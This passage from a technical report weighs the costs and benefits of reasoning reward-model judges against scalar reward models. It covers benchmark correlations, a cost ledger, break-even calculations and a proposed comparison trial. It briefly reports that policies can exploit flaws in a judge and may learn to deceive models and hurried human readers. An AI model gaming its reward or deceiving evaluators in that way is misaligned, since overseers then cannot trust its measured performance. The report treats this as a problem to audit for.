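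The benchmark also has to match the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than general benchmarks do.

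Accuracy scores also cannot capture the effect of model family. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different family. An experiment that compares a Qwen judge with a Llama scalar model on a Qwen policy therefore gives the judge an advantage unrelated to its critiques.

### Predicting results from the reasons

Most of this evidence concerns scalar models. Zhou and colleagues left generative judges out of their best-of-five test because including them would have required too many AI judgements. The same accuracy may also mean something different for a judge that reasons, as it did in the gold-standard experiment described earlier.

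*R-Align* compares two judges that both write before choosing, RRM-32B and an ordinary Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy was nearly equal on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, for example). *R-Align* used each judge to train a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the other kept improving.

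The paper explains the difference by the judges' reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the Qwen3 judge. Counting a verdict only if its reasons are also sound gives scores of 30.6% and 44.5%:

74.7% × (1 − 0.59) = 30.6%

74.1% × (1 − 0.40) = 44.5%

Across the judges that the team used to train policies, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policies' results, and the stricter score correlated at 0.95.

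The stricter score, which checks a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, is a promising way to choose between judges, but it relies heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It unsurprisingly gave itself the best score, with unsound reasons in only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The score also can't compare a judge with a scalar model, which gives no reasons, so a developer still has to train policies with each to compare them.

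### The full ledger

A fair account of costs covers human labels, calls to a teacher model, reward model training, judgements made during policy training, and audits of the results. Published comparisons usually report one or two of these costs. The example below uses quantities from experiments described earlier and assumes that a GPU costs $2 an hour.

| Entry | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 20,000 pairs at an assumed $1 | $20,000 |
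| Teacher calls | 164,000 judgements at $0.007 to $0.05 | $1,100 to $8,200 |
| Training the judge | 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours | $1,600 to $3,000 |
| Judgements in one long run | 9.8 million, using 3,840 GPU-hours | $7,700 |
| Audits | 1,000 answers at 5 minutes each and $30 an hour | $2,500 |

The developer pays for labels, teacher calls and training once per reward model, but pays for judgements with every policy. Audits also recur, because each new policy may exploit different flaws in the judge. Scalar models need audits too, so only the difference in audit costs matters in a comparison.

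Published training costs tend to cover only the final run. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried four strengths for the penalty that keeps DeepSeek-GRM close to its starting point. The reinforcement learning stage took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the four trials used about 8,000 if each ran to the end. A developer who copies the published settings avoids most of this computation, but adapting the method to a new base model may require another search.

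### When a judge pays for itself

Suppose a judge and a scalar model lead to equally good policies, and the judge needs fewer human labels but costs more to run. Each judgement uses up part of the saving. The break-even point, where the saving is gone, is

break-even number of judgements = labour saved / extra cost per judgement

If the judge needs 20,000 fewer preference pairs at $1 each, and each judgement costs $0.0005 more than a scalar score, the break-even point is $20,000 / $0.0005 = 40 million judgements. The judge is cheaper overall if the developer replaces it before reaching that number.

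The assumed cost of $0.0005 per judgement is reasonable for a small judge on the developer's own hardware. A judgement cost about $0.0008 in the ledger's long run, at $2 per GPU-hour. The figure of 20,000 pairs is much less certain, because nobody has measured how many labels a judge saves when the policies are equally good.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last two columns give each break-even point as a number of training runs, one using Nvidia's run of about 820,000 judgements and the other using the longer run in the ledger.

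| Change | Labour saved | Extra cost per judgement | Break-even judgements | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0.0005 | 40 million | 49 | 4.1 |
| Judge saves only 5,000 pairs | $5,000 | $0.0005 | 10 million | 12 | 1.0 |
| Pairs cost $0.10 | $2,000 | $0.0005 | 4 million | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Specialists label at $25 a pair | $500,000 | $0.0005 | 1 billion | 1,221 | 102 |
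| Eight votes per answer | $20,000 | $0.004 | 5 million | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Commercial judge at $0.007 | $20,000 | $0.007 | 2.9 million | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| AI labels at $0.05 would do | $1,000 | $0.0005 | 2 million | 2.4 | 0.2 |

If a judge replaces specialist labels, the saving could cover the cost of using it in a hundred long runs. If AI labels are good enough to train the scalar model, the saving lasts only a fifth of the way through the first long run. The price of the labels therefore matters at least as much as the judge's efficiency.

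One-off costs lower the break-even point further. The training in the ledger costs about $1,300 to $2,700 more than training a judge that doesn't reason. If the scalar model needs no teacher, the teacher calls add $1,100 to $8,200 to the difference. Subtracting both from the $20,000 leaves about $9,100 to $17,600, so the break-even point falls from 40 million judgements to between 18 and 35 million.

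The formula does not apply when the policies differ in quality. A developer could then ask what it would cost to reach the judge's result another way. If it took a scalar model with 72 billion parameters to match a judge with 8 billion, the scalar model would need about five times as much arithmetic per answer as a single written judgement. The judge might then be cheaper from the first rollout, even if it saved no labels. But if a scalar model with 13 billion parameters were enough, the judge would have no advantage in arithmetic and would take much longer.

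### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train policies from the same starting model using the trained judge and four other reward models. The table lists these four alternatives and the explanation each would rule out if the judge's policy still performed better.

| Rival | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Scalar model on the same base, with the same human labels | The base model or the labels account for the result |
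| Larger scalar model with the same cost per answer | Any extra compute would have helped as much |
| Scalar model trained on the judge's own verdicts | The judge's knowledge matters, but it could have labelled pairs once in advance |
| Prompted judge on the same base, without training | The base model could already judge this well |

The most informative baseline is a scalar model trained on the judge's verdicts, but few studies include one. A judge's verdicts may contain information that the human labels lack, because the judge learned from a stronger teacher or because its base model reasons well. If a scalar model can learn this information from a few hundred thousand pairs labelled by the judge, the developer pays for those labels once and runs the fast scalar model from then on. Generating written judgements during policy training is necessary only if the judge evaluates the policy's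 new answers better than a scalar model trained on its earlier verdicts. The gold-standard experiment suggests that it might, although the reasoning judges in that experiment had also learned from the gold standard's reasoning.

The larger scalar model should match the judge in measured GPU cost, because counting arithmetic operations greatly understates the cost of generating text. Each reward model also needs its own tuning, as Nvidia's smaller scalar models did. The best number of passes over the preference data is unsettled, since Wang, Lee and colleagues found that one pass worked best, while Malik and colleagues found that more than one could help. A fair trial would give every design the same tuning budget and repeat the main comparison on a second base model, in case the first suits only one design.

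A claim of cost-effectiveness needs more than one run per reward model. If repeated runs with the same settings give win rates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two reward models is about 4.5 points with three runs of each and 2.9 points with five. Many of the differences between policies reported so far are smaller than that, and most come from one run each.

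The trial should also compare the policies at several points in training, such as after 100, 400 and 1,200 steps, which requires only saved copies from the same runs. The policy that leads early may not stay ahead, so the best choice of reward model may depend on how long a run the developer plans.

People should judge the final answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They need enough time, along with search tools and a way to run code, because a policy that has learned to deceive a model may also deceive a hurried reader. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate w that differs from 50%, the trial needs about

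number of comparisons = 7.84 × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

Detecting a win rate of 55% takes 784 comparisons, and detecting one of 52% takes 4,900. Comparing the policy trained with the judge against its four rivals at three points in training, at the 52% level, would take about 59,000 human comparisons. These would cost $59,000 at $1 each, and careful reading would cost several times as much. Programs should score the requests that have checkable answers, and judges from unrelated companies could provide a further check.

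The trial would be expensive but within reach of a large laboratory. The long run in the ledger used 7,680 GPU-hours, including the policy's share. Three such runs for each of the five reward models would take up to 115,000 GPU-hours, or $230,000 at $2 an hour. A laboratory could save money by first comparing the trained judge with the scalar model that learned from its verdicts. If policies trained with the scalar model perform as well throughout a long run, the laboratory can use the judge as a labeller and skip the other runs.
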